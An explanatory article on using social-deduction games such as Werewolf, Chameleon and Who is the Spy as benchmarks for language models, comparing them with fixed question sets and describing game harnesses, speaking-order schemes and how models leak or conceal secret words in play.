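# Social-deduction games between language models as benchmarks, compared with fixed question sets

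## Fixed question sets and games between models

A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are lists of questions with known answers. Since 2023, researchers have also used social-deduction games, which are party games where some players have a secret role or secret information and the others try to find them. Several models sit at one virtual table, where they talk, accuse each other and vote, and the rules of the game determine who wins.

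### How a fixed question set works

A fixed question set is a benchmark of prepared questions with an answer key. MMLU, one of the best known, asks multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. GSM8K contains school-level arithmetic word problems. A program sends the model each question and marks the reply right or wrong by comparing it with the key. The model's reply to one question doesn't change any other question, so the questions can be asked in any order or all at once.

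The score on a fixed question set is accuracy, the share of right answers. Because accuracy is an average over separate questions, its standard error is easy to estimate. For an accuracy of $s$ on $n$ questions, it is about $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. If a model gets 80% of 400 questions right, the standard error is two percentage points, so another model at 81% is effectively tied with it.

Question sets can also cover social matters. The questions in FANToM, for instance, are about what the people in a conversation know and believe. In *SOCIALGYM*, a collection of 22 games for language models, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) grant that such tests give reproducible scores but object that they cannot test how a model behaves over many turns. A model might correctly answer that a character would want to keep a secret, yet reveal its own secret halfway through a discussion.

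### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Much of the text that language models are trained on comes from the web, where benchmark questions also appear, often with their answers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 widely used text benchmarks, 56 of which were public. If a question was in a model's training data, the model may remember the answer, and its score then overstates its ability.

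An answer alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned it out or remembered it, so testers need a separate check. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) regard GSM8K and MMLU as prone to contamination, and in *Interactive Benchmarks* they included such a check in their own test. The test has 46 puzzles, each a short and seemingly absurd story with a hidden explanation that the model must uncover by asking questions. Before the real test, they had six models give the explanation from the story alone. None of the models got a single puzzle right, which is decent evidence that they had not memorised the solutions. A model could still half remember a solution and recognise it after a few questions.

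Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is the example Akhtar and colleagues give: the top systems have almost the same score. They also propose a way to measure the condition. Take the five best scores on a benchmark, from $s_1$ down to $s_5$, and divide the gap between first and fifth by the standard error of that gap:

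$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index runs from 0, where the leading models are clearly separated, to 1, where they are indistinguishable. To keep very large test sets from dominating, the standard error uses the square root of the number of questions rather than the number itself, so a set of 10,000 questions counts as 100. For a set that size, if the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 80%, the index is about 0.02. If the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.8, which falls in the band for "high" saturation.

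*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures that summarises the study, reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, with 14 of those in the top band. The exact count depends on how many questions go into the formula. With all 10,000 included, the two-point gap above would be more than four standard errors wide and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The index also rises when the leaders are bunched at a low score, which its inventors prefer to call stagnation. "Nearly half" is therefore a fair description of how often the leaders are hard to tell apart under one reasonable setting, but not of how many tasks have been solved.

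Contamination can speed up saturation, but Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test sets private made little difference. This is weak evidence, because their sample had only four private sets. Benchmarks also saturate because models get better at the task itself. The usual response is to release a harder set, as when MMLU-Pro followed MMLU, and other sets continually add new questions. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points out that writing and checking good questions takes so much time and money that it is hard to keep the sets up to date with the models. It proposes keeping the old questions and having a judge compare how two models reached their correct answers.

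### What changes when the test is a game

A model's score on a question set depends on the model and the questions, whereas its result in a game depends on the model, the role it drew, its opponents and the rules, so the result can change even when the model doesn't. For example, a weak spy can survive if the other players are inattentive. He et al. state that a model's score depends on whom it plays, and to address this they have every model play every role against all the others. Converting the results into a rating for each model on a common scale takes a further statistical step.

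Each turn in a game also depends on the turns before it. The third player to describe its word has to react to the two descriptions already given, and the fourth player then reads all three. Two games with the same players and the same word can differ from the first description onward, so no tester could have written the right third description in advance.

A single move in a game has no answer key, but the rules decide the game's outcome. This is the main appeal of games for Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), whose *Game Arena* is a platform where language models play chess, poker and Werewolf. They also expect games to resist saturation, because the opponents improve along with the models. This holds as long as someone keeps adding strong opponents. If the opponent pool (the set of models against which a model is rated) stays the same for years, the best models could all end up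 winning nearly every game, and the ranking at the top would be as uninformative as that of an old question set.

### Two forms in between

Some tests use conversation without a game. In MT-Bench, a strong model grades the replies in a multi-turn conversation. In SOTOPIA, two models act out a social situation, and a person or another model grades them on seven scales, including believability, keeping secrets and reaching one's goal. These conversations are new each time, which helps against both contamination and saturation. The weak point is the judge, and He et al. list known biases of model judges, which favour answers for their position, length or similarity to the judge's own writing.

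*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023), an early work on word games, used both a judged test, DEEP, and a game, SpyGame. In DEEP, a model describes a given word in an "aggressive" mode that reveals a lot and a "conservative" mode that reveals little, and GPT-4 judges whether the descriptions are accurate. In SpyGame, several models describe words to one another and try to identify the spy among them. The description task is much the same in both, but only in SpyGame can another player benefit from a description that is too clear.

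In the other intermediate form, the judge checks facts instead of rating quality. Yue and colleagues call this an interactive proof, and the 46 puzzles use it. In each of 20 rounds, the model may ask a yes-or-no question or submit a full explanation. The judge, a second model that has the true solution, answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant", where "both" means that the question mixes true and false parts. It answers explanations only with "correct" or "incorrect". A wrong explanation uses up a round, and the puzzle counts as solved only if the model submits a correct one within the 20 rounds. The same procedure works for mathematics, where the model asks whether an intermediate claim is true.

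When a model has to find a hidden solution by questioning a verifier, what it learns next depends on what it chose to ask, as in a game. The task otherwise resembles a fixed question set, because the solution is the same for every model and could leak into training like any answer key. The verifier isn't competing with the model, but it is also a language model, so it can answer wrongly when it misunderstands a question. Yue and colleagues separately classify games against opponents who can bluff, using poker and a repeated game of trust as their cases.

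### The rules of the games

Who is the Spy, Chameleon and Spyfall are word-description games, in which players take turns describing a secret word while one of them, the spy, has a different word or none. A clue is a player's public description in one turn. In these games and in Werewolf, the players who hide are the minority side and those trying to find them are the majority side.

**Who is the Spy**, also known as Undercover, has many versions. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) gives complete rules for six players. Five civilians receive the same word, such as "banana", and the spy receives a related one, such as "apple". Each player describes their word in one sentence, which must fit the word and must not repeat an earlier clue. The players then vote simultaneously and cannot abstain, and the player with the most votes is out. The civilians win if they vote out the spy. The spy wins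 by surviving until two players remain, or if three votes in a row are tied. The version in *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) allows two spies, who win once there are as many spies as civilians. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) uses four players and holds a single vote after several rounds of clues.

At the start, each player knows only its own word. In most versions, including that of He and colleagues, players aren't told which side they are on, so the player with "apple" has to notice from the others' clues that they are describing something else. How soon that happens depends on how similar the two words are. *Inferring Latent Intentions* includes the pair Earl Grey tea and Ceylon tea, for which many honest clues fit both words.

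In **Chameleon**, all players see a card with a list of words on one theme (16 words in He and colleagues' version). Everyone except the Chameleon also knows which of these is the secret word. The Chameleon knows its role, but the others do not know who it is. Each player gives a clue, then the group discusses and votes on who the Chameleon is. The Chameleon wins if the group votes for someone else, or if it is caught but correctly guesses the secret word. The other players must therefore show one another that they know the word without letting the Chameleon work it out.

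In **Spyfall**, every player except the spy knows a location, such as a hospital, and the spy knows that it is the spy. The players question each other about the location, and the spy has to answer as if it knew it. The other players win if they agree on the right suspect. The spy wins if they fail to do so or if it names the location. In the published card game, each round has a time limit and the spy may stop play at any time to guess. The version by He and colleagues ends the round with a vote and omits the mid-round guess.

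In Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' version of **Werewolf**, also called Mafia, eight players receive roles: two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four plain Villagers. The Werewolves know each other, and so know everyone's side, while the other players know only their own role. At night, the Doctor protects one player, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Werewolves choose a victim. During the day, the survivors learn who died and that player's role, debate, and vote to exile a suspect, whose role also becomes public. The village wins when both Werewolves are gone, and the Werewolves win when they equal the remaining players in number.

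In this version, the Doctor may not protect itself, or protect the same player two nights in a row. Without these limits, the Seer could reveal its role immediately and be protected every night. He and colleagues use six players, replace the Doctor with a Witch who has potions, and keep the roles of dead players hidden, so the village has less information.

The kind of deception depends on what the players know. A Werewolf pretends to know less than it does, while the spy in Spyfall and the chameleon in The Chameleon pretend to know more than they do. In Who is the Spy, players aren't told their roles, so each must work out whether it is the spy before it knows whether to deceive the others.

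### Question set and game side by side

Games have some fixed material that can leak. *Inferring Latent Intentions* publishes its ten word pairs, and a model that had learned them would know the other side's word from the start, though not which side it was on. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish the full records of their games, from which later models could learn how today's models play. They also raise a problem that question sets do not have, which is that earlier results cannot be repeated against the same opponents once companies retire those models.

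He and colleagues spent about $170 on access to commercial models for a tournament of 4,588 matches, and about $20 on the question sets they ran for comparison. These amounts are only roughly comparable, because they took some question-set scores from published results and ran the freely available models on their own machines.

| | Fixed question set | Social-deduction game |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | The questions and the answer key | The rules, the roles and often a stock of words |
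| What counts as correct | A reply that matches the key | No key for a single move; the rules decide which side wins |
| What can leak into training | Questions together with their answers | Word lists, strategy advice and records of past games |
| Cost | Usually one reply per question | Many replies per game, and many games per pair of models |
| Repeatability | Anyone can run the same list again and expect nearly the same score | Needs the same opponents, roles and prompts, and even then each game runs differently |

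## How a game between models is run

A harness is the program that runs a game between models. It deals the roles, controls who sees which message, prompts the models and reads their moves. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so for every move the harness sends it the rules, the player's private information and what has happened so far. Each request, together with the model's reply, is known as a call.

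### The game loop

*Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* gives the loop for SpyGame, its version of Who is the Spy, as a short algorithm:

1. Deal the words. The harness takes a pair of related words, picks one at random for the spy and gives the other to everyone else. Each player's history starts with its own word and the number of players.
2. Ask for clues. The harness calls the players one after another, and each replies with a clue.
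3. Append each clue to the shared history before the next call, so that later players can read it.
4. Ask for votes. Each player in turn names a suspect, and its vote also goes into the history.
5. Remove the player with the most votes.
6. Check the end condition. If the removed player was the spy, the civilians win. If only two players remain and one of them is the spy, the spy wins. Otherwise the loop goes back to step 2.

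In this algorithm, votes enter the history one at a time, so the last voter can see how the others voted and vote the same way. Versions with simultaneous votes prevent this.

In an invented first round, Players 1, 2 and 4 have the word "guitar" and Player 3 has "violin". The harness calls them in numerical order.

| Player | Word | Clue | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guitar | "It has strings and a wooden body." | Player 3 |
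| 2 | guitar | "People often sing while they play it." | Player 1 |
| 3 | violin | "You can hear a whole section of them in an orchestra." | Player 2 |
| 4 | guitar | "Beginners usually start with a few chords." | Player 3 |

Player 1 has only its own word to work from, and its clue would fit many instruments. When the harness calls Player 3, the prompt contains the word "violin" and two clues. Strings and a wooden body fit a violin, but few violinists sing while they play. A careful player would suspect that the others have a different word and would give a clue that fits both words. Player 3 doesn't notice the mismatch and describes a violin.

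In the vote, Players 1 and 4 choose Player 3, because orchestras rarely include guitars. Player 2 votes for Player 1, whose clue it finds evasive. Player 3 still assumes that everyone has "violin" and votes for Player 2 because of the singing. With two votes, Player 3 is eliminated, and the civilians win after eight calls.

A single vote could have changed this. If Player 4 had voted for Player 1, the group would have removed a civilian and played a second round with three players. If Player 3 had voted for Player 1, Players 1 and 3 would have tied with two votes each, and the published algorithm has no rule for ties. A program that takes the first name with the highest count would then remove Player 1 because it is listed before Player 3.

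*SpyGame*, the game's public code page by Skytliang, records a match among four copies of GPT-4. Three had the word "BERT" and the spy had "GPT". Both are language models, but BERT is mainly for analysing text and GPT for writing it. In the first round, the spy described a system that can "mimic human conversation", which fits GPT much better than BERT. Yet three of the four players voted out a civilian, two of them because it had called its word a "method" when others had described a tool or a system. In the second round, the spy said its word was good at "creating coherent text", and both remaining civilians voted it out. In explaining its votes, the spy treated "GPT" as everyone's word until the end.

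### SpyGame's set-up and results

In the 2023 experiments, the tested model always played the spy against three GPT-3.5-Turbo players, and it wasn't told that it was the spy. The experiments used 50 word pairs, and the tested model could get either word of a pair. The harness shuffled the speaking order and the order of the names on the ballot because the models tended to favour certain positions.

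Each model's win rate is an average over 100 games:

| Tested model | Win rate as spy |
|---|---|
| Text-Davinci-002 | 0.16 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 |

With 100 games, the standard error of each rate is four to five percentage points, so the order of the lower three could be due to chance. GPT-4's lead is less likely to be, since two further runs with different random seeds gave 0.34 and 0.32.

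If all votes were random, the spy would survive the first vote with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 2/3, and so would win half of its games. Even GPT-4 won less often than that as the spy, so the spies' clues were helping the GPT-3.5-Turbo players identify them.

The score also depends on the steps the harness requires before a model moves. In SpyGame, a player privately guesses the other side's word and reasons about each player's word and identity. GPT-4's win rate fell from 0.33 to 0.26 without the guessing step and to 0.21 without the reasoning step. Both drops are too small to measure precisely with 100 games, but they are in the expected direction, since a player that hasn't considered what the other word might be has little reason to be vague.

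All of these models have long been superseded, so the win rates don't measure what current models can do. The design is also narrow, because the tested model never plays a civilian and only plays against three copies of one weak opponent.

### Why each player needs its own calls

Having one model write the whole game as a script in a single call would be cheaper, but the prompt would contain both words and identify Player 3 as the spy. The model could then make Player 3 look very skilful by writing a clue that fits a guitar, without having to infer anything from the earlier clues.

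Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, measured this effect in scenes between two characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a chair. They compared three set-ups:

- One model knows everything and writes both parts.
- Two separate agents each know only their own character's private information.
- Two separate agents can also read each other's private information.

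GPT-3.5 and Mixtral each ran 450 scenes in each set-up, and GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters reached their goals. Overall, agents with private information scored significantly lower than either a single model writing both sides or two agents who could read each other's goals. In the bargaining scenes, the single writer also did better than the two agents who could read each other's goals. Its characters always reached a deal, whereas separate agents tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely. Knowing the other side's secrets and controlling what the other side does therefore both seem to inflate scores.

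Those models are old and the scenes weren't games, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. But the reason for separate calls still holds, because a stronger model would probably make better use of a word its character isn't supposed to know.

When one model fills several seats, each seat needs its own calls to the model and its own history. If GPT-4o plays both Werewolves, for example, the two can coordinate only through messages that the harness delivers. If the prompt instead contained everything and told the model to ignore what its character doesn't know, nobody could check whether it had.

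He and colleagues give each player a private message buffer. Each message goes to everyone, one team, or one player. A speech in the daytime debate goes to every living player, a Werewolf's vote on whom to kill goes only to the Werewolves, and the result of the Seer's inspection goes only to the Seer. On a player's turn, its prompt contains the rules, its goal, any secret it has, the messages it was allowed to see, and the actions available to it. The model answers in a fixed format that the program can read.

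Harnesses also differ in how much of the game's history they send to the models. SpyGame's algorithm keeps every clue and vote. In *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024), where models play Werewolf against each other, each player has a record of game events and what its role has let it learn, and writes itself a summary of the debate at the end of every round. Summarizing keeps prompts short, but a player that leaves a contradiction out of its summary may be unable to use it later.

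### SocialGym, a current system

Six of the 22 games in SocialGym, the collection by He and colleagues, have hidden roles: Chameleon, Spyfall, Undercover, Werewolves, Insider and Resistance. In Insider, a group finds a word by asking yes-or-no questions while one player secretly knows it. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions that hidden spies try to sabotage. The other 16 games include the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining over tokens, bluffing games such as Liar's Dice, and a version of the television show *Survivor*.

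One engine runs all the games. It treats each game as a state machine, which is a list of phases with a rule for what comes after each. For every phase, a configuration file lists which roles may act, what kinds of action are legal, in what order the players move and who sees the messages. Werewolves has five phases in a fixed cycle, three at night and two during the day. The engine checks after every turn whether a side has won, and it stops a game of Werewolves after 40 turns if no side has. The engine contains no game-specific rules, so a new game needs only its own files and a short script.

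The ten models range from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The others are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of Google's Gemma3 and three more Qwen models. All ten are well below the best models of 2026, including GPT-5-mini, which came first overall. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that two stronger models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard in January.

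In SocialGym's hidden-role games, one model fills every seat on one side and a second model fills every seat on the other. Ten models make 45 pairs, and each pair plays each game six times, three times with each model on each side, for a total of 270 matches per game. The harness shuffles the seats. In games without teams, such as Coup, a different model fills each seat. The tournament's 4,588 matches took 155,971 model calls, or about 34 per match. A reply that the engine can't read counts as no action.

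This schedule removes both weaknesses of the SpyGame design, since every model plays every role and meets nine different opponents. But a model's teammates in the hidden-role games are always copies of itself, so a civilian team may do well partly because the copies easily interpret one another's messages. The tournament doesn't test how well a model works with civilians that reason or write differently.

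### Who speaks next

The harness also has to control who speaks when, which matters because discussion affects who wins. He et al. replayed 270 matches of Werewolves with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion phase, and the Werewolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%. To test whether discussion helped the villagers only by letting them write out their reasoning before voting, they also ran a version that replaced each public speech with a private reasoning turn. The Werewolves still won 69% of those matches, so most of the benefit to the villagers came from what other players said.

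A **fixed speaking order** is the simplest arrangement. Everyone speaks equally often, and in a word-description game each player gives one clue per round. But the first speaker always has the least information and the last speaker the most. A harness can even this out over many games by shuffling the seats.

Random speaking order can mean several things. In Skytliang's sample match, the harness called the players in a shuffled order and kept that order for the second round. The AIWolf Contest, a yearly Werewolf competition for AI agents, draws a new order for every turn of the debate. A player who speaks last in one turn and first in the next therefore speaks twice in a row, while in a five-player game, one who speaks first and then last waits through eight speeches. SocialGym's engine can instead draw one player at random for each speech. With four players and four speeches, a given player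 then has a $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, chance of not speaking at all.

**Simultaneous replies** work well for votes, because no player can copy another, but less well for clues. If all four players in the guitar example had written their clues at once, Player 3 would have had no warning, and two guitar players might have given the same clue through no fault of their own.

**Bidding** lets the players influence the order themselves. In Werewolf Arena, the daytime debate has eight turns, and before each turn the players state how much they want to speak:

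| Bid | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Prefers to listen |
| 1 | Has some general thoughts |
| 2 | Has something critical and specific to add |
| 3 | Urgently needs to speak next |
| 4 | Has to answer someone who addressed it directly |

The highest bidder speaks. If several players tie, the harness picks one at random, with better odds for those the previous speaker mentioned. In one game, after the Seer exposed a Werewolf called Ginger, she and the other Werewolf, Jackson, both bid 4, while the other players bid 0 or 2. Bailis and colleagues found that most players bid 0 at the start of a game, when there was little to discuss, and that players who had just been mentioned bid 4 about 40% of the time.

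Bidding makes the decision to speak part of the test, and models differ in how often they speak. In ten games between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4's Werewolves took 3.13 of the eight turns on average, and Gemini's took 1.75. Bailis and colleagues think GPT-4's talkativeness helped Gemini's villagers by giving them more speeches in which to spot a Werewolf. That is plausible, but ten games are too few to establish it.

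Bidding for turns to speak takes a lot of computation, since eight players and eight turns can require up to 64 bids for eight speeches. Eight turns may also be more than a debate needs. Bailis and colleagues had the players cast trial votes after every speech, which didn't count and were kept out of the players' memory. By the second to fifth speech, on average, one player had enough trial votes against them to be exiled.

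Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf benchmark in which each day has three rounds of discussion. In each round, a player may pass or speak once to defend itself, attack someone or offer analysis. Defenders speak first, then attackers, then analysts, so an accused player can answer before the accusations continue.

All of these methods still have players take turns, as did every earlier study of language models in social-deduction games that *Time to Talk* (2025) reviewed. *Time to Talk* introduces an agent for Mafia that decides for itself when to send a message. The AIWolf organisers have since added a track without fixed turns to their 2026 competition. Each agent may speak at any time during a ten-minute conversation, up to four times a day.

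Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues (2026) entered an agent in that track and describe it in *Beyond What to Say*. They object that in both Werewolf Arena and *Time to Talk*, a player decides whether to speak before it has anything particular to say. Their agent drafts several thoughts, then rates from 1 to 5 how much each is worth saying now. It normally speaks if the best thought scores at least 4.0, or 4.3 if someone else is expected to answer. It always replies when another player addresses it directly.

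Ten people watched 60 recorded games and compared this agent with a simpler one that considered only whose turn it seemed to be. Four preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the new one, and three saw no difference. The most common complaint about the new agent was that players ignored questions put to them. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the new agent makes five model calls each time it considers speaking, while the simpler one makes two. A slow model can take as long as it needs in a game with turns, but without turns the game also measures its speed, and other players may mistake a late answer for an evasive one.

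## Describing a word without giving it away

Each clue in a word-description game should convince the speaker's allies that the speaker knows the word, without letting the opponent, who reads the same clue, work it out. A more specific clue is more convincing but also helps the opponent. This trade-off is sharpest in Chameleon, where the players who know the word (called Citizens in SocialGym) can catch the Chameleon and still lose if it then guesses the word.

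### A worked example with 16 words

Suppose a Chameleon card lists 16 animals. Eight of them fly: owl, bat, eagle, parrot, pigeon, seagull, bee and butterfly. The other eight are horse, dog, tiger, snake, frog, rabbit, elephant and shark. The secret word is "owl". Before anyone speaks, the Chameleon has 16 equally likely candidates. This is 4 bits of uncertainty, because finding the word would take four yes-or-no questions that each halve the list.

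Now take the Citizens' side. With four players, each Citizen starts with a suspicion of one in three for each of the others. A Citizen's clue always fits "owl". A Chameleon that has to speak first can only pick an animal at random and describe it. If its clue is precise enough to leave $k$ candidates, the chance that "owl" is among them is $k/16$. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion that remains after a fitting clue is

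$$\frac{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{k}{16}}{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{k}{16}+\frac{2}{3}} = \frac{k}{k+32}$$

| First clue | Candidates left | Bits left | Chance that a caught Chameleon guesses the word | Other Citizens' suspicion of the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alive" | 16 | 4 | 6% | 33% |
| "Wings" | 8 | 3 | 13% | 20% |
| "Flies at night" | 2 | 1 | 50% | 6% |
| "Hoots" | 1 | 0 | 100% | 3% |

"Wings" tells the Chameleon little, but a Chameleon could easily have said it by luck. "Flies at night" removes almost all suspicion from the speaker and leaves the Chameleon with an even chance of guessing correctly between owl and bat. "Hoots" lowers suspicion by only three more points and doubles the Chameleon's chance of winning if caught, so the extra information hurts the Citizens much more than it helps them.

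Clues can also give the word away in combination. "Wings", "Feathers" and "Flies at night" each leave at least two candidates, but only the owl fits all three. A Citizen who speaks late therefore has to consider what the earlier clues have revealed. A revealing clue does more harm if the Chameleon hasn't spoken yet, because after "Hoots" it can safely say "Feathers" and look like a Citizen.

### How models handle the trade-off

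Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, analysed this trade-off mathematically and then had models play the game. Their baseline is a team of Citizens that says nothing informative and always votes for the first player. In a four-player game with 16 words, this team catches the Chameleon a quarter of the time. A caught Chameleon guesses the word wrong 15 times out of 16, so the Citizens win 23% of games.

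They also prove that Citizens can do better with a strategy agreed in advance. Take four players and 15 words. The first Citizen names 12 words that include the secret one, the next names 9 of those 12, and so on down to 3. The Chameleon also has to drop three words on its turn, without knowing which ones are safe. If it drops the secret word, every Citizen notices. Those still to speak reveal nothing more, and all of them vote for the Chameleon, which must then guess among the three words it dropped. If nobody drops the secret word, the Citizens vote for the first player. With $N$ players and $l(N+1)$ words, they win with a probability of at least

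$$\frac{\ln(N+1)+0.4}{N}\cdot\frac{l-1}{l}$$

which is about a third in this case. Ordinary clues can't pick out sets of words so exactly, and the models had no chance to agree on a code, so this is a limit for comparison rather than a fair target. The 23% is a fairer one, since random votes would also catch the Chameleon a quarter of the time.

In games where the same model filled all four seats, none of the six models reached a 23% win rate as Citizens. Citizens played by GPT-5 won no games. They voted out the Chameleon in 64% of games, but it then guessed the word every time. Citizens played by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B won between 2% and 6% of games, and those played by Qwen3 32B won 11%. Each figure comes from at most 100 games, so the order of the models means little, but all of them are well below 23%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with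 its reasoning effort set to low.

The clues were too revealing. GPT-4.1 picked the right word about 85% of the time when it saw only the first Citizen's clue from one of its own games, and about 95% of the time when it saw all the clues. Karabag and colleagues also tried a crude method that uses no language model and counts how often web pages contain both the clue and each candidate word. Given one clue from GPT-4o, this method found the word about 40% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

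Vaguer clues alone barely help the Citizens win. When Karabag and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to be as cryptic as possible, caught Chameleons guessed the word 68% of the time, down from 86%. But the Citizens also caught the Chameleon only 22% of the time, down from 44%, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%.

A stronger intervention, which shifted the model's internal activations in the direction associated with concealment, lowered the guess rate to 48% and raised the win rate to 11%. For "Burger King" on a card of fast-food chains, the unmodified model gave the clues "Whopper", "Bun" and "Patty", while the modified model gave "Sandwich", "Fries" and "Vessel". "Whopper" identifies the chain because it is the name of Burger King's own burger, whereas "Vessel" doesn't rule out any chain and would make most players suspicious.

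### When the speaker may be the spy

Players in Who is the Spy usually don't know which side they are on. A clue that fits only the speaker's own word helps a civilian but incriminates the spy.

A sensible first clue fits both the player's own word and words close to it. In the earlier example with "guitar" and "violin", "You have to tune it" would have been safe for all four players. Civilians also have a reason to avoid specific clues, because a spy that works out their word can describe that word instead of its own, although naming it doesn't win the game.

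In SocialGym, He and colleagues found that only one of the ten models, GPT-5-mini, switched from describing its own word to blending in with the civilians. In one game, the civilians had "telescope" and two spies played by GPT-5-mini had "microscope". After a civilian mentioned an observatory, the first spy said it would take its object to an observatory "to study distant objects in the sky", and the spies won. This clue would be illegal under rules that require clues to fit the player's own word. Spies that blended in this way were eliminated in the first round 19% of the time, compared with 37% for spies that kept describing their own word. Some of that difference may come from GPT-5-mini's general skill.

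### Rating a clue without a game

Some tests score a single clue outside a game. The earliest is DEEP, the test of detailed and vague descriptions in *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models*. It uses 40 target words in Chinese and English. The detailed description can be up to 100 words long. For the vague one, the model lists similar words, then uses at most 10 words to describe what they have in common, so that others can't guess the target.

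GPT-4 then rates from 1 to 5 how well each description matches the target word and how well it matches some distractors, which are other words chosen in advance. A good detailed description scores high on the target and low on the distractors, while a good vague one should score lower on the target and higher on the distractors. Two people used the same method to rate the descriptions written by three of the models.

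For detailed descriptions, people and the judge agreed, and all three models averaged at least 4.78 on the target. For vague descriptions they did not:

| Model | Model judge's rating for the target | Average human rating for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.81 | 3.83 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.76 | 3.46 |
| GPT-4 | 4.38 | 2.85 |

A lower number means the word is better hidden. The judge ranked Vicuna, the weakest of the three models, as the best at hiding the word, while people ranked it the worst. For GPT-4's vague descriptions, people gave the target 2.85 and the distractors 2.83, so the target hardly stood out. The judge gave them 4.38 and 3.06, which would mean the target was still fairly obvious.

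The likely reason is that the judge was shown the word and asked how well the description matched it. "An animal that flies" is accurate for an owl, so a judge that takes the question literally should give it a high mark, although nobody could guess "owl" from it. The human raters seem to have taken guessability into account. They used the scale very differently, averaging 2.08 and 3.62 for GPT-4, but both ranked GPT-4 first at hiding the word and Vicuna last. A newer judge might do better, but accuracy would still be the wrong thing to ask about. The human ratings were meant to confirm the judge's scores, but they cast doubt on its scores for vague descriptions.

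Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SNEAK*, replace the rating with two listeners, both played by language models. A model sees a category, a list of up to 12 words and the secret word, and writes a clue of one to five words. One listener, the ally, knows the secret word and has to pick the clue out of a set of six, where the other five are general terms for the category. The other listener, the chameleon, sees only the clue and the list, and has to pick the word. Utility is the probability that the ally assigns to the right clue, and leakage is the probability that the chameleon assigns to the secret word. Both are rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means certainty:

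$$\text{score} = \text{utility} \times (1 - \text{leakage})$$

If the ally is certain of a clue and the chameleon can't decide between two of 12 words, the score is 0.55. If the chameleon has only one candidate left, the score is 0. The clue "Fetch" for "dog" scores close to 0 because both listeners recognise the word. Avsian and Heck give "rabbit" for "hat" as an example of a good clue, which makes sense to someone who already has the word in mind but doesn't point to it directly.

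On a scale of 0 to 100, people scored 59, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22 and GPT-5.4 scored 21. Both models scored below a baseline that just gives another name for the category, which scored 28 even though its clues contain almost no information about the word.

But the comparison is unfair to the models, which were told to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to look for a property that sets it apart from the other candidates. People were told to keep the answer from being obvious, and to avoid the most distinctive feature if it would give the word away. The human score also counts only the best of three people's clues for each word. A model that followed its instructions would give the word away, so the results are weak evidence of how well it could hide a word if asked to. The scoring method is still a clear improvement on DEEP's, because it measures whether a listener who hasn't been told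 the word can guess it.

A game can also count the two kinds of failure separately. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game in which two teammates share four numbered keywords. On each turn, one of them gives three hints that stand for a three-digit code, and both the other teammate and an opponent who can't see the keywords try to decode it. Hints that are too obscure cause the teammate to fail, while hints that are too obvious let the opponent intercept the code. The team loses after two failures of the same kind and wins if it survives eight turns.

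Since all players see each code after the turn, the opponent gradually collects several hints for every keyword. A hint that was safe on the first turn may give the keyword away when combined with later ones. Lupu and colleagues found that the models were much worse at giving hints than at intercepting them, and the opponent won more often in most pairings.

### Leaks during play

In SocialGym's version of Chameleon, each of the five players gives a clue and then speaks once in the discussion. He et al. searched the Citizens' messages for the secret word itself. Saying the word is a much cruder failure than giving an overly specific hint.

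Five of the ten models gave the word as their clue. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, did so in every game. In one of them, the category was "weather event", the word was "sleet", and all four Citizens said "sleet".

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as a clue, but in the 27 games each played as the Citizens, GPT-5-mini named it in the discussion in 19 (70%) and GPT-4o in 26 (96%). In one game with the word "rugby", GPT-5-mini's Citizens gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then said in the discussion that these clues "all point to rugby". Players are asked to justify their suspicions in the discussion, and the obvious way to do that is to show how well each clue fits the word.

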